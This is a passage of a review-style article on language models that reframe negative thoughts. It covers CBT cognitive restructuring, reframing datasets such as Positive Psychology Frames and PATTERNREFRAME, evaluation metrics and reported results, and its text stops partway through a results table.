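# Language models that reframe negative thoughts

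## What cognitive reframing is and what a model is asked to do

Cognitive reframing means replacing a negative thought with a more balanced and believable one, called the reframe. A negative thought here is something a person tells themselves about a situation, such as "I'll never finish my degree". Therapists also call reframing cognitive restructuring, and emotion researchers call it cognitive reappraisal. It is part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy in which client and therapist work on the habits of thought and behaviour that keep the client unwell.

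Since 2022, researchers have built language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that write reframes or help people write their own. A well-written reframe can still irritate the person who receives it, and people can like one that doesn't improve their mood. Studies have therefore measured success in different ways.

### Situation, thought and emotion

The cognitive half of CBT holds that feelings come from how people interpret events, often automatically and without noticing, rather than directly from the events themselves. Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, give the example of a client who has made a mistake at work. The mistake is the situation, the thought is "When my boss learns about my mistake, they will fire me", and the emotions are fear, worry and sadness. A colleague might make the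 same mistake, think "I'd better fix that before lunch", and feel only mild annoyance. If the feeling depends on the thought, then changing the thought should change the feeling, even though the mistake remains.

Therapists look for cognitive distortions in such thoughts. These are recurrent errors of thinking, which some papers call "thinking traps". Catastrophizing means assuming the worst case, such as being fired over one mistake. Fortune telling means treating a guess about the future as fact ("I'll never get promoted now"), and mind reading means treating a guess about other people's opinions as fact ("Everyone in the office thinks I'm careless"). All-or-nothing thinking allows only extremes, and overgeneralizing draws a sweeping conclusion from one experience. The categories can overlap. In *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*,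 Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2024) identify both catastrophizing and fortune telling in a struggling student's thought, "I'll never complete my PhD".

In therapy, the client usually writes the situation, the thought and the emotion in separate columns on paper, then lists the evidence for and against the thought. The client in the example has some evidence for it, since a previous boss punished mistakes. The evidence against it is stronger, because the current boss has given good feedback, offered a promotion three months ago, and kept on a colleague who reported a mistake. The client also names the distortion, before or after weighing the evidence depending on the therapist's version of the exercise. Finally, they write an alternative thought, that the boss may want the mistake corrected but won't fire them for it, and rate the emotion again.

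That alternative is not especially cheerful, since it concedes that there was a mistake and that somebody will have to fix it. Berwian and colleagues describe a method in which the therapist asks questions and the client arrives at the new view on their own. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, call the work "uncomfortable by design" because it means challenging an interpretation that a sympathetic listener would be inclined to agree with.

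A client can also accept the alternative and still be afraid. Berwian and colleagues hypothesize that restructuring changes what a person would say about the likely consequences of owning up, but that the fear may come from a slower kind of learning that responds mainly to experience. They propose that vividly imagining the conversation with the boss could bring the fear into line with the new belief. If they are right, treatment involves more than giving the client a convincing alternative.

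### How well the technique works when people deliver it

The most direct evidence on restructuring by itself comes from *Cognitive restructuring, behavioral activation and cognitive behavioral therapy* (2021), a network meta-analysis, which pools trials to compare treatments that few trials have compared directly. It covers 45 trials of individual, face-to-face treatment for adult depression, with 3,382 participants. Restructuring alone reduced scores on measures of depression by 0.57 standard deviations more than usual care and 1.20 more than a waiting list. Behavioural activation, which encourages activities that lift mood without trying to change thoughts, did about as well, as did full CBT. The 95% confidence interval for restructuring against usual care runs from 0.08 to 1.07, so the true benefit could be anywhere from close to nothing to very large.

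The evidence for CBT as a whole is stronger. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults*, published in 2025, pools 375 trials with 32,968 patients and reports effects between 0.5 and 1.0 standard deviations for depression and several anxiety disorders. Effects were larger in trials where the control group waited for treatment than in trials where it received usual care.

It is harder to say how much of CBT's benefit comes from restructuring, the work on thoughts. Berwian and colleagues cite an early trial in which adding cognitive therapy to behavioural therapy gave depressed patients no extra benefit, and a large analysis of internet-delivered CBT in which restructuring had weaker effects than other components. Results from 2026 differ by condition. In *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, restructuring was the only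 component with consistent gains in fatigue, physical function and depression at follow-up. In *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma*, no single component had a significant effect on depression. Restructuring probably helps many people, but nobody has shown that it is what makes CBT work.

The evidence is even thinner for people working alone, as most users of a reframing tool would. Carey and colleagues (2025) pooled trials of CBT for depression in primary care. *CBT for depression in primary care*, the National Elf Service's summary of their review, reports an effect of 0.39 for computerised treatment against inactive controls. The effect for self-help CBT was 0.21 across five studies and was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated 82% of all included studies at high risk of bias.

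Balance may also matter less than the theory implies. In *Vindicating pollyanna?*, Murphy, Vittorio and Strunk (2023) randomly assigned 230 participants to a worksheet on either cognitive restructuring or positive thinking. Negative feelings fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Among participants who already had good CBT skills, the positive-thinking worksheet raised positive feelings more. But the experiment covers only the minutes around one worksheet, and an unrealistically hopeful thought might help at first but fail a week later, when events contradict it.

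### The task for a model

In *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) define the task as generating a reframe R, given a situation S and a negative thought T. In their running example, S is "I participated in a hackathon and I lost" and T is "I'll never become a successful programmer". One possible R is "Just losing one hackathon doesn't define my failure". They want R to be relatable, helpful and memorable.

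This is a much smaller job than the therapist's. The client who made a mistake at work could cite a promotion offer and a forgiving boss as evidence, but neither S nor T contains them. A model given only "I made a mistake at work" and "they will fire me" has to stay general or guess, and reframes can easily include guesses. The same paper opens with a researcher who fears that a conference will reject their submission. The sample reframe credits the submission with a "novel methodology and potential impact", though neither the situation nor the thought mentions these qualities. The researcher would know whether the submission has them, but a model would be making them up.

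The one-line task also skips the questioning that leads a client to the alternative thought. Some later systems include it. *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026) prompts the model to find the specific thought, connect it to a recent situation and emotion, gently notice possible thinking patterns, and help the user write the balanced thought themselves.

### Three ways to rewrite the same thought

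Language researchers studied sentiment transfer before reframing. Sentiment transfer flips a text from negative to positive, even if the meaning changes. *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing* (Ziems, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a restaurant review in which "this was a bland dish" becomes "this was a tasty dish". The paper proposes positive reframing as an alternative, in which the rewrite takes a more positive viewpoint but must not contradict the original. The rewrite uses one or more of six strategies from positive psychology, such as optimism or thankfulness. The reframed review is "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one", which still implies that the dish was poor.

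To see how cognitive reframing differs from both, suppose someone cooks dinner for friends, the main dish turns out bland, and they think, "Everyone thinks I'm a terrible cook, and nobody will come next time."

| Treatment | Possible result | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment transfer | "Everyone thinks I'm a wonderful cook, and everybody will come next time." | The topic and sentence structure | The meaning, and any link to what happened |
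| Positive reframing | "It wasn't my best dinner, but I'm glad my friends came." | The admission that the dinner went badly | The worry about the friends, which goes unanswered |
| Cognitive reframing | "The dish was bland, but I don't know what my friends thought, and one dinner doesn't make me a terrible cook." | The facts of the situation | The certainty of the original thought |

Sentiment transfer leaves both distortions in place, because the cook still assumes they know what others think and what will happen, even though the assumptions are now positive. Positive reframing shifts attention elsewhere without disputing anything. Cognitive reframing disputes the thought, as it must when the evidence doesn't support it, but doesn't change the facts of the situation.

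The border between positive and cognitive reframing is less clear in practice. Ziems and colleagues worked with single short texts that mix the situation with the thought about it, and some of their own examples drop a distorted belief. In one, a student concludes from a failed test that they are "too stupid for school". The reframe is that everyone slips up now and then, which a CBT therapist could also have accepted.

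### Steering a model and scoring what it writes

Researchers get reframes from a general-purpose language model in two main ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its parameters. Ziems and colleagues did this with 6,679 pairs of original and reframed texts. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged and puts examples in the prompt instead. Sharma and colleagues used it in 2023 with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. For each new thought, they selected the five most similar cases from a set that mental health practitioners and graduate students had written. The method is still in use. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) describes a system that uses a series of prompts to take GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, through the steps of restructuring, with a few worked examples for each step.

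Scoring the output is harder. A simple approach is to use overlap metrics, which compute how closely the model's text resembles a reference reframe written by a person. BLEU measures how many of the model's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. ROUGE, in its basic form, measures how much of the reference appears in the model's text. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms earn some credit.

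In the bland dinner example, the reference might be "One bland dinner doesn't make me a terrible cook." A model might write "I can't know what my friends thought unless I ask," which is a sensible reframe but shares no words with the reference. Another model might write "One bland dinner does make me a terrible cook," which matches eight of the reference's nine words but confirms the negative thought. Real data have the same problem because a thought can have many good reframes. For their 2023 dataset, Sharma and colleagues asked the experts for two different reframes of every thought.

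Ziems and colleagues found that automatic scores can differ widely from human ratings. GPT-3, working from a few examples in its prompt, got a BLEU score of 2.9, against 10.3 for BART, a smaller model that they had fine-tuned. But human raters found GPT-3's reframes more positive (4.17 against 3.81) and slightly more fluent. They also found them less faithful to the original meaning (3.73 against 4.13), so the low BLEU score did reflect a real weakness. BERTScore matched the human ratings less well. A version of GPT-2 trained only on the reframing data scored 89.6 to BART's 89.3, although raters gave it only 3.11 for meaning. Reframes drawn at random from the training set, regardless of the text they were supposed to answer, still scored 84.8.

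Human judgement is also imperfect, because people disagree. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often people who label the same text independently choose the same label, usually with a correction for chance. The correction matters a good deal. For example, if two annotators each marked 90% of thoughts as distorted at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect, so Cohen's kappa, a common corrected score, is 0.5.

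Ziems and colleagues asked three annotators which strategies each of 100 reframes used. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.32 to 0.68 depending on the strategy, which the paper calls moderate. Annotators can also disagree about distortions. If one labels "I'll never complete my PhD" as catastrophizing and another labels it as fortune telling, neither has made a mistake. But a model that has to match a single label will be marked wrong about half the time on thoughts like that one, even if its labels are reasonable.

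## Rewriting stressed tweets in a positive light

Ziems and colleagues proposed positive reframing in 2022 and drew on the study of conversation to explain how a rewrite can be hopeful without contradicting the original text. Speakers can convey something without stating it, so a reframe may leave the bad news unstated, as the one about the bland dish did, but may not deny it.

The rule against contradiction also has a psychological basis. The paper cites research suggesting that faked positivity can do more harm than good, so a rewrite that ignores the facts might leave its reader worse off. To teach models the task, the team built Positive Psychology Frames, a dataset of tweets and their reframes.

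### Collecting the reframes

No public dataset of texts with labelled cognitive distortions existed at the time, so the team used tweets with the hashtag #stressed. Other keywords, such as "pet peeve", mostly turned up tweets without distortions. Tweets were also conveniently short, since 280 characters usually hold a single idea. The team started with more than a million #stressed tweets posted between 2012 and 2021 and dropped replies, retweets, tweets with links and tweets under 30 characters. They then used automatic tools to remove tweets whose sentiment score wasn't negative and tweets that looked offensive.

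Next, 204 crowdworkers who had passed a short test on recognizing the strategies rewrote a random sample of 8,687 tweets, with two workers assigned to each tweet. They could choose one strategy or combine several, and they recorded which ones they used. Software rejected rewrites that were very short or nearly identical to the tweet. The team also removed rewrites that lectured the author, such as "you should find hope" in answer to "I feel hopeless". After cleaning, 8,349 pairs remained.

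The workers could choose from six strategies. The table lists them from most to least used, with examples from the paper, some shortened.

| Strategy and share of reframes | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism, 48.7% | Stresses what is good about the situation | An exhausting week of work → the weekend is here, with time to relax and watch favourite shows |
| Neutralizing, 36.1% | Swaps negative words for neutral ones | "Wendy's customer service is terrible" → "Wendy's customer service could use some improvement" |
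| Growth mindset, 25.4% | Treats the difficulty as a chance to improve oneself | "I'm such a lazy procrastinator" → "I'm determined to learn better time management" |
| Impermanence, 19.5% | Points out that bad things pass, or that others go through them too | Midterms next week and a packed weekend → by the end of next week the midterms will be over |
| Thankfulness, 13.0% | Expresses gratitude | Not wanting to be at home and hoping work will call early → thankful for a job worth getting out of bed for |
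| Self-affirmation, 10.1% | Names the author's own strengths or values | An urge to throw a tantrum → feeling overwhelmed is normal, and I'm strong enough to get through it |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the average reframe uses about one and a half strategies. Some strategies change more than others. Neutralizing softens the wording without changing the opinion, whereas growth mindset can replace a fixed view of oneself with a plan. The strategies are not clearly separated. The paper's discussion of optimism includes "expectations for a bright future", but the label's definition excludes merely predicting better times, which sounds more like impermanence. That may be one reason annotators' agreement on optimism was only 0.44.

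The workers who wrote the reframes saw only one tweet from each stressed person and had to imagine the rest of the situation. In the thankfulness example, the reframe doesn't address what may be the most worrying part of the tweet, that the person who wrote it doesn't want to be at home. A second group of annotators rated how likely someone in the original situation would be to say something like the reframe. Average scores ranged from 3.53 out of 5 for neutralizing to 4.03 for impermanence. It is somewhat reassuring that other strangers found the reframes plausible, but the people who wrote the tweets might have judged them differently.

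### One string and three ways to use it

Ziems and colleagues trained their models on each example as a single string. It starts with the words of the tweet. Six yes-or-no tokens follow, one for each strategy, and then the words of the reframe, with special markers separating the parts. If the string *g* has *N* tokens, training maximizes

(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*g*ᵢ | *g*₀, …, *g*ᵢ₋₁)

which is the average log-probability of each token given all the tokens before it. This is ordinary language-model training. The model learns to reframe because the reframe comes last, so predicting it well means using the tweet and the strategies that precede it.

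Here, *s* is the tweet, *ψ* is the set of strategies and *t* is the reframe. In the unconstrained mode, *p*(*t* | *s*), the model gets only the tweet. In the controlled mode, *p*(*t* | *s*, *ψ*), it also gets the strategies to use, much as a person might ask for a thankful version. In the strategy-predicting mode, *p*(*t*, *ψ* | *s*), it writes a reframe and labels the strategies itself. During testing, the controlled models got the strategies that the human writer had used for that tweet, which gave them a hint about the human reframe that the overlap metrics would compare their output with.

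The team fine-tuned six models, all small and old by today's standards. BART and T5, which read a whole input before writing an output, did best. For comparison, the team gave GPT-3 and its open-source imitation GPT-Neo five examples in the prompt. It also tested two systems that reused reframes from the training set. One picked a reframe at random, and the other picked the one a worker had written for the most similar tweet.

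### Scores above the human references

Three raters scored 50 items from 1 to 5 on how well the reframe kept the meaning, how positive it was and how fluently it read.

| Source of the reframe | Meaning | Positivity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (the references) | 3.80 | 3.82 | 4.18 |
| BART, controlled | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.27 |
| BART, strategy-predicting | 4.09 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| BART, unconstrained | 4.13 | 3.81 | 4.15 |
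| GPT-3, five examples | 3.73 | 4.17 | 4.27 |
| Reframe of the most similar tweet | 3.45 | 3.97 | 4.16 |
| Random reframe | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.60 |

Controlled BART beat the human references on all three scales, even though it was trained on such references. Perhaps individual crowdworkers are sometimes careless, and training on thousands of their reframes smooths out the lapses. But the scales also suit the way BART writes. Its controlled outputs were about 40% longer than the references, and many of them repeat the tweet and add a hopeful clause. Given the tweet about throwing a tantrum, BART copied it in full and added, "But I'm strong, and I know I can handle it." Copying the tweet preserves its meaning, and the extra clause makes it more positive. The crowdworker left out the crying and screaming and wrote that it's normal to feel overwhelmed sometimes. That version loses detail, but it's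 arguably kinder, because it tells the person that their reaction isn't strange.

The system that borrowed a reframe from a similar tweet is a useful check on the rating scales. Its reframes were written for other people's problems, yet raters found them more positive than the real references and gave them 3.45 for meaning. This can happen because a sentence like "I know that this will pass" fits almost any stressful week.

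The paper concludes that GPT-3 and GPT-Neo "fail to preserve the meaning" of the tweets and that supervised training may be the most viable option. GPT-3 scored 3.73 for preserving meaning, well below BART's 4.23. But it scored about as well as the human references written by crowdworkers, since the gap was only 0.07 and could easily be chance with 50 items.

None of the three scales measures whether a reframe would help anyone. Clinicians later gave a low helpfulness score to the reframes of a model trained on this dataset.

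### Where the reframes fail

Ziems and colleagues also counted the mistakes in 100 outputs of controlled BART, their best model. In 26% of the outputs the change was insubstantial, as when "I hate it" became "I don't like it". Another 9% contradicted the tweet, 6% contradicted themselves and 2% contained made-up details, such as a good night's sleep in the reframe of a tweet about nosebleeds in the bath. If no output falls into two categories, 43 of the 100 reframes were faulty, even though the model had outscored people. Insubstantial changes, the most common fault, barely lower a score for preserving meaning because the text stays nearly the same.

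The example of a contradiction is more debatable. BART rewrote the tweet "Feel like crying, this math class is impossible to pass" as "This math class is hard, but I know I can pass it." Under the rules of positive reframing this is an error, because it denies what the author said. A cognitive behavioural therapist would probably want to dispute the word "impossible" too. From a therapist's point of view, the problem is that the rewrite replaces one unfounded certainty with another. "This class is hard, and I don't know yet whether I'll pass" would be easier to believe, but it still contradicts the tweet. A dataset that forbids contradiction will tend to steer models away from disputing negative thoughts, which is central to cognitive reframing.

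A worse failure appears among the paper's examples of success. Someone had tweeted, "Could someone just give me like $1000?", and said that worrying about rent, bills and food money "is just the worst". Controlled BART, using the growth mindset strategy, rewrote the tweet as "I need to learn how to manage my money better" and added that this would end the stress about rent, bills and food.

Nothing in the tweet suggests that its author manages money badly. They may budget carefully but earn too little, or may have just lost a job. The reframe presents a shortage of money as a personal fault. Like BART's reframe, the crowdworker's reference for the same tweet recommends making a budget. The growth mindset strategy encourages this advice. The dataset defines the strategy as seeing a challenge as an opportunity "for the author specifically to grow or improve themselves", so anyone applying it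 to unpaid rent must find something about the tenant to improve. Raters could give the result full marks because it mentions the rent, sounds constructive and reads well.

Almajed and ALdayel (2025) later tried to measure this kind of mismatch in *Incongruent Positivity*, which sorts misplaced encouragement into three types. A dismissive reply implies that the person is overreacting, a minimizing reply plays the problem down with generic advice, and an unrealistic reply offers solutions detached from the person's circumstances. The rent reframe arguably fits the last two. The researchers collected 745 Reddit posts, about half on grief and stress and the rest asking for advice on relationships and everyday matters. They paired each post with its highest-ranked human reply and a reply from a language model. Annotators labelled the replies for misplaced positivity, four of the six strategies,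 and a new strategy, relatability, in which the helper shares a similar experience.

The model was more prone to misplaced positivity than the people, particularly on serious topics. But the comparison favored the people, because readers had voted their replies to the top, while the model was Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest chat models available. A stronger model might do much better, though larger models can have this problem too. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), mental health professionals praised a chatbot's empathy but warned of "toxic positivity". In one dialogue, the chatbot answered "That's a great example!" when the user had hardly managed to give an example against a distorted thought.

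Ziems and colleagues point out another risk of the dataset. Because every negative text has a positive partner, anyone can swap the two and train a model to make positive text more pessimistic. They also mention that people could use reframing to hide hateful messages from detection. They don't consider the reversal a particularly new danger, since sentiment transfer already allowed something similar, but they require users of the data to sign an agreement that encourages ethical use. The dataset probably adds less risk today, because a general chat model can produce the same gloomy rewrites from a one-line instruction.

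### Later systems

The advantage of fine-tuned models over prompted ones didn't last long. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), by Ziems and a partly different team, tested newer OpenAI models on the same task with an instruction and no examples. A behavioural health nurse with a psychology degree rated the reframes without knowing where they came from. Text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, scored 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the source and the task, against 4.2 for the human references and 4.1 for a fine-tuned T5. Its only statistically significant leads were over the human references, in relevance and fluency. One nurse's ratings are weak evidence, but they show no sign of the drift in meaning that had counted against GPT-3 a year earlier.

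The researchers also ranked the reframes blind and counted a win for a model only when both judges agreed. GPT-3.5 beat the human reference 56.1% of the time, text-davinci-003 48.5%, the fine-tuned T5 45.0% and GPT-4 39.4%. The researchers could not interpret the scores from the overlap metrics. They argue that once models match or surpass the human references, scoring by resemblance to those references becomes an "invalid construct", meaning it no longer measures what it is meant to. Controlled BART had arguably reached that level in 2022.

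Researchers who worked on style transfer kept using the metrics anyway. According to Jia, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Positive Text Reframing under Multi-strategy Optimization*, Xu and colleagues separated a text's style from its content in 2023, and Sheng and colleagues split the task into paraphrasing and sentiment transfer. Jia and colleagues kept BART and T5 but changed both the training and the choice of output. Their training loss has three parts:

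*L* = *L*(sentiment) + 0.2 *L*(content) + *L*(language)

The language part is the usual next-word objective. For the sentiment part, a separate classifier estimates the probability that the output is positive, and the loss falls as that probability rises. The content part compares two attempts at the same reframe, one generated by always taking the most probable next word and the other by random sampling. If the sampled attempt has the higher BLEU score against the human reference, training makes it more likely, and if it has the lower score, less likely.

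At test time the system writes several candidates and picks one. For a tweet *x*, strategies *ψ* and a candidate reframe *y*, Bayes' rule gives

*p*(*y* | *x*, *ψ*) ∝ *p*(*ψ* | *y*, *x*) × *p*(*x* | *y*) × *p*(*y*)

The system estimates the three factors with a strategy classifier, a BLEU score for textual similarity and a language model's fluency score, and keeps the candidate with the highest product. The classifier is the least reliable of the three. Its F1 score, which falls when it misses a strategy or wrongly reports one, ranges from 0.48 for self-affirmation to 0.73 for thankfulness, out of a maximum of 1.

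The best version of BART in the controlled mode raised BLEU from 10.1 to 11.4. Most of the benefit came from choosing among candidates, because without that step BLEU fell to 9.4, below the 2022 model. Human raters gave the new BART 4.42 for meaning and 4.10 for positivity, and the new T5 4.38 and 4.22. The baseline scores for BART in the comparison are identical to those Ziems and colleagues published. If new raters scored only the new outputs, part of the apparent improvement over 2022 may reflect more generous raters.

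Individual outputs are also less impressive than the averages. For a tweet from someone too stressed to fall asleep, the new BART's optimistic rewrite was "I'm going to have to stay up all night tonight", with peace of mind as the reason.

Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and concluded that small models remain worth studying. GPT-3.5 overlapped less with the reference texts, scoring a BLEU of 5.3 with five examples, against 12.0 for their unconstrained BART. On their own measure of whether a text counts as a positive reframe, GPT-3.5 scored 99.8 out of 100 without examples, against BART's 87.3. They didn't ask human raters to compare the two. In their printed example, the tweet's author complains of the longest week of their life. GPT-3.5 invented a week "full of new experiences and opportunities", while the new BART wrote about being glad about Friday and called the week "very challenging",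 which adds almost nothing.

Other researchers have used the same 6,679 training pairs to teach models to reason before they rewrite (*Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting*, 2024). The newest work focuses on how people explain events rather than on tone. For *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write explanations for events from several public datasets, including Positive Psychology Frames. After automatic filtering and expert review of the uncertain cases, they had 42,000 examples. Their work is based on a 1970s theory that people are more vulnerable to depression if they habitually attribute bad events to causes that are internal ("it's my fault"), stable ("it will never change") and global ("it affects everything"). A reframe should move the explanation towards causes that are external, temporary or specific.

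Zhou and colleagues replaced overlap metrics with a language model that scores each reframe from 1 to 5 on how far the explanation has shifted, whether it avoids catastrophizing, how coherent it is and whether it includes some way of coping. On 1,000 reframes, these scores ranked the texts almost exactly as three human raters did, with an average correlation of 0.95. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, but every model fell short of the human reference. This result doesn't conflict with those from 2022 and 2023, because the scales and references are different. The best models of late 2026 are also much stronger than the ones tested and might close the gap.

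Preference training improved two smaller models considerably. For each prompt, the team generated several reframes, had the scoring model pick the best and the worst, and trained the small model to favour the better one. Coping scores rose most, from an average of 3.0 to 4.1 on the task of making a stable cause look temporary. Because a model trained this way may learn to score well without writing better reframes, the team also ran a blind comparison with a human expert who did not see the scoring rules. The expert preferred the retrained model's version in 84 of 100 pairs.

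In this theory's terms, the mistake in the rent example was that the reframe moved the cause from outside to inside, from the author's lack of money to the author. A score for attributional shift should catch that, although the advice to make a budget could still earn points for coping. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model trained to make causes look temporary might tell someone whose wages never cover the rent that it's just a bad month. Zhou and colleagues warn that forcing such shifts on people who face "genuine external adversity" is a form of toxic positivity, and they want clinicians to keep control of any use with patients.

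## Datasets of thoughts written to show each distortion

Ziems and colleagues collected tweets about stress without checking whether each one contained a cognitive distortion. For *Training Models to Generate, Recognize, and Reframe Unhelpful Thoughts*, Maddela, Ung and colleagues (2023) instead paid crowdworkers to write thoughts that showed a particular distortion, and then to reframe them. The resulting English dataset, PATTERNREFRAME, contains 9,688 thoughts and 26,507 reframes.

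The team wanted practice material for people learning CBT on their own. Learners have to spot a distortion before they can answer it, and the paper argues that self-help courses lack examples that fit a learner's circumstances. A book has room for only a limited number of examples, but a model could write new ones for a nurse, a retired musician or a parent of two. The team therefore trained models to produce distorted thoughts as well as to correct them.

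### From an invented person to a set of reframes

The ten distortions come from *Feeling Good*, a 1980 self-help book by David Burns. Five have already come up: catastrophizing, fortune telling, mind reading, all-or-nothing thinking and overgeneralizing. The others are discounting the positive (insisting that good experiences don't count), mental filtering (dwelling only on the bad details), personalization (taking too much of the blame), should statements (demanding certain behaviour whatever the circumstances) and labelling (thinking "I'm a terrible athlete" after one fall from a skateboard).

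The paper's screenshots make it possible to follow one thought through the process:

1. A worker gets a distortion, here should statements, and a persona, which is a short list of facts about an invented person. This one is a musician who likes video games and has had the same job for two years. The worker writes that they like video games and "everybody else should love it as much as me".
2. Five workers read the thought and tick every distortion they find in it. If most of them tick "None", the team discards the thought.
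3. Workers write three reframes, with five strategies as optional suggestions. One reframe of this thought ends, "Other folks like other things, and that's OK by me!"
4. Five workers mark which reframes remove the distortion without contradicting the thought. The team keeps those that a majority approves, an average of 2.74 per thought.

The five strategies come from the tweet dataset, with thankfulness merged into optimism. For the tweets, neutralizing meant softer wording, but here it means challenging an unrealistic thought and replacing it with a realistic one, which is close to cognitive reframing itself. Even so, the workers who checked the reframes found optimism and growth mindset more often than neutralizing.

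Workers had to pass a short test, and the final dataset includes only work from those with a good record of approved writing. They still disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.355 for the distortions and 0.454 for whether a reframe was valid. Agreement on distortions was low partly because the categories overlap. Workers often confused discounting the positive with mental filtering, and fortune telling with catastrophizing. The score for reframes is more worrying, because workers' votes determined which reframes the models were trained on.

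Some reframes in the paper's table are kinder than the original thoughts but keep the same distortion. In one example, a person tries out for a surf team, the coach avoids them, and they conclude that he doesn't like their skills. The reframe, "I'm sure the coach always tries to appear neutral during try-outs", is still mind reading. Another person missed a trip to Yellowstone and expects never to see the park. In the reframe, they will "definitely go next year", which is still fortune telling.

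### Generating, recognizing and reframing

Maddela and colleagues gave models three tasks. The first was to write a thought that matched a given persona and distortion. The second was to name the distortion in a given persona's thought, or answer "None". The third was to write a reframe, given the persona, thought and distortion. For the two writing tasks, the team fine-tuned BART, T5 and R2C2, a larger relative of BART built for dialogue. They compared these with text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3.5, prompted with one worked example. Because their access was limited, they ran GPT-3.5 on only 100 test items.

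| Model | BLEU, writing thoughts | BLEU, reframing | BERTScore, reframing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 25.3 | 69.7 | 93.5 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 24.5 | 69.9 | 93.6 |
| R2C2, fine-tuned | 25.5 | 70.0 | 93.7 |
| GPT-3.5, one example | 24.9 | 51.5 | 91.7 |

Human raters found that GPT-3.5 removed the distortion more often than any fine-tuned model, although it had clearly the worst overlap scores for reframing. Nine people answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 outputs, and every model removed the distortion in over 70% of cases. GPT-3.5 also did best at writing distorted thoughts, where it scored higher than the crowdworkers on fluency and on showing the assigned distortion.

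The high BLEU scores probably reflect how the crowdworkers wrote. Many of their reframes copy the start of the thought and change only the end, so a model can match much of the reference by copying too. In one example, someone thinks that last week's date was a total fail and "I'm going to be single forever". R2C2 returned the thought word for word. GPT-3.5 wrote that the date wasn't a great match but that the person was open to meeting someone new.

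Removing a distortion is also easier than answering it. In another thought from the paper, a person blames themselves for having obsessive-compulsive disorder and says they deserve it. GPT-3.5's reframe calls the disorder "something I'm learning to manage" and doesn't address the blame. T5's reframe, "It's not my fault," is blunt but addresses the person's belief.

Variety matters as well as quality in practice material. The paper reports that GPT-3.5's thoughts were far more varied than the fine-tuned models', with a score of 0.586 against 0.1 or less. But the score is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs, so it tends to fall as the amount of text grows. GPT-3.5's score covers 100 thoughts, whereas the full test set has 6,807. Some of the difference is therefore due to the amount of text, and the paper doesn't show how much.

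A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a model suited to sorting texts into categories, recognized distortions better than GPT-3.5. The team trained it on the share of votes each distortion had received, so it could learn that a thought can fit two labels. With similar distortions grouped together, RoBERTa was right more than 72% of the time in every group except the one that combined personalization and labelling. When the team reordered the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, 40% of its answers changed.

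The "None" category made RoBERTa's task easier than in real use. The team filled it with small talk, such as a line about someone's hobbies, and with thoughts paired with the wrong persona. A model can learn from these examples to tell distorted thoughts from small talk, but not from justified worries.

### Real sentences from a Chinese counselling site

A Mandarin dataset comes closer to that harder distinction. *Detection and Positive Reconstruction of Cognitive Distortion sentences* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences from PsyQA, a collection of questions people posted on a Chinese psychology site. Two postgraduates with a background in psychology checked 4,001 sentences for Burns's ten distortions and found at least one distortion in 1,129 sentences (28%). They agreed 88% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 60% agreement, so if the 88% is uncorrected, the corrected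 score would be around 0.7. That is much higher than in PATTERNREFRAME, although deciding whether a sentence is distorted at all is easier than choosing among ten labels.

Lin and colleagues object that Ziems and colleagues rewrote every tweet in their sample, including those with no distortion. The tweet about rent money, for example, contained no error of thinking to correct. Lin and colleagues' own count supports the objection, since nearly three quarters of the sentences from people seeking psychological help contained no distortion. They also object that the thoughts in PATTERNREFRAME and in C2D2, a Mandarin dataset, are artificial.

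They take their reframing strategies from broaden-and-build theory, which holds that positive emotions widen what people notice and consider doing, help undo the effects of negative emotions, and over time build lasting psychological strengths. They link particular emotions to five strategies: optimism, gratitude, individual growth, a relaxed mindset and acceptance. For example, a student who failed an exam concludes that they must be an idiot. The relaxed reframe is that everyone makes mistakes and others failed too. The accepting reframe is that the student is struggling with the subject and could ask classmates for help.

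The theory explains why a positive reframe might help, but doesn't require the reframe to be accurate. In another example, someone is exhausted and thinks they will never succeed despite working hard. The optimistic reframe is that persevering "will yield positive results", which nobody can know.

Forty-two students who had passed a test wrote 1,900 reframes, one for each strategy. The team then compared GPT-3.5 with ChatGLM-6B, a small open Chinese model. They tested each model with five examples in the prompt and again after training it on the new data. They trained ChatGLM with P-tuning, which adds a small set of trainable values to each layer and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Twenty-nine people rated the results from 1 to 5.

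| Source of the reframe | Meaning kept | Positivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student writers | 4.04 | 4.17 | 4.02 |
| ChatGLM-6B, P-tuned | 4.08 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 3.57 | 3.79 | 3.60 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 3.05 | 3.25 | 2.95 |
| ChatGLM-6B, prompted | 2.92 | 3.29 | 2.87 |

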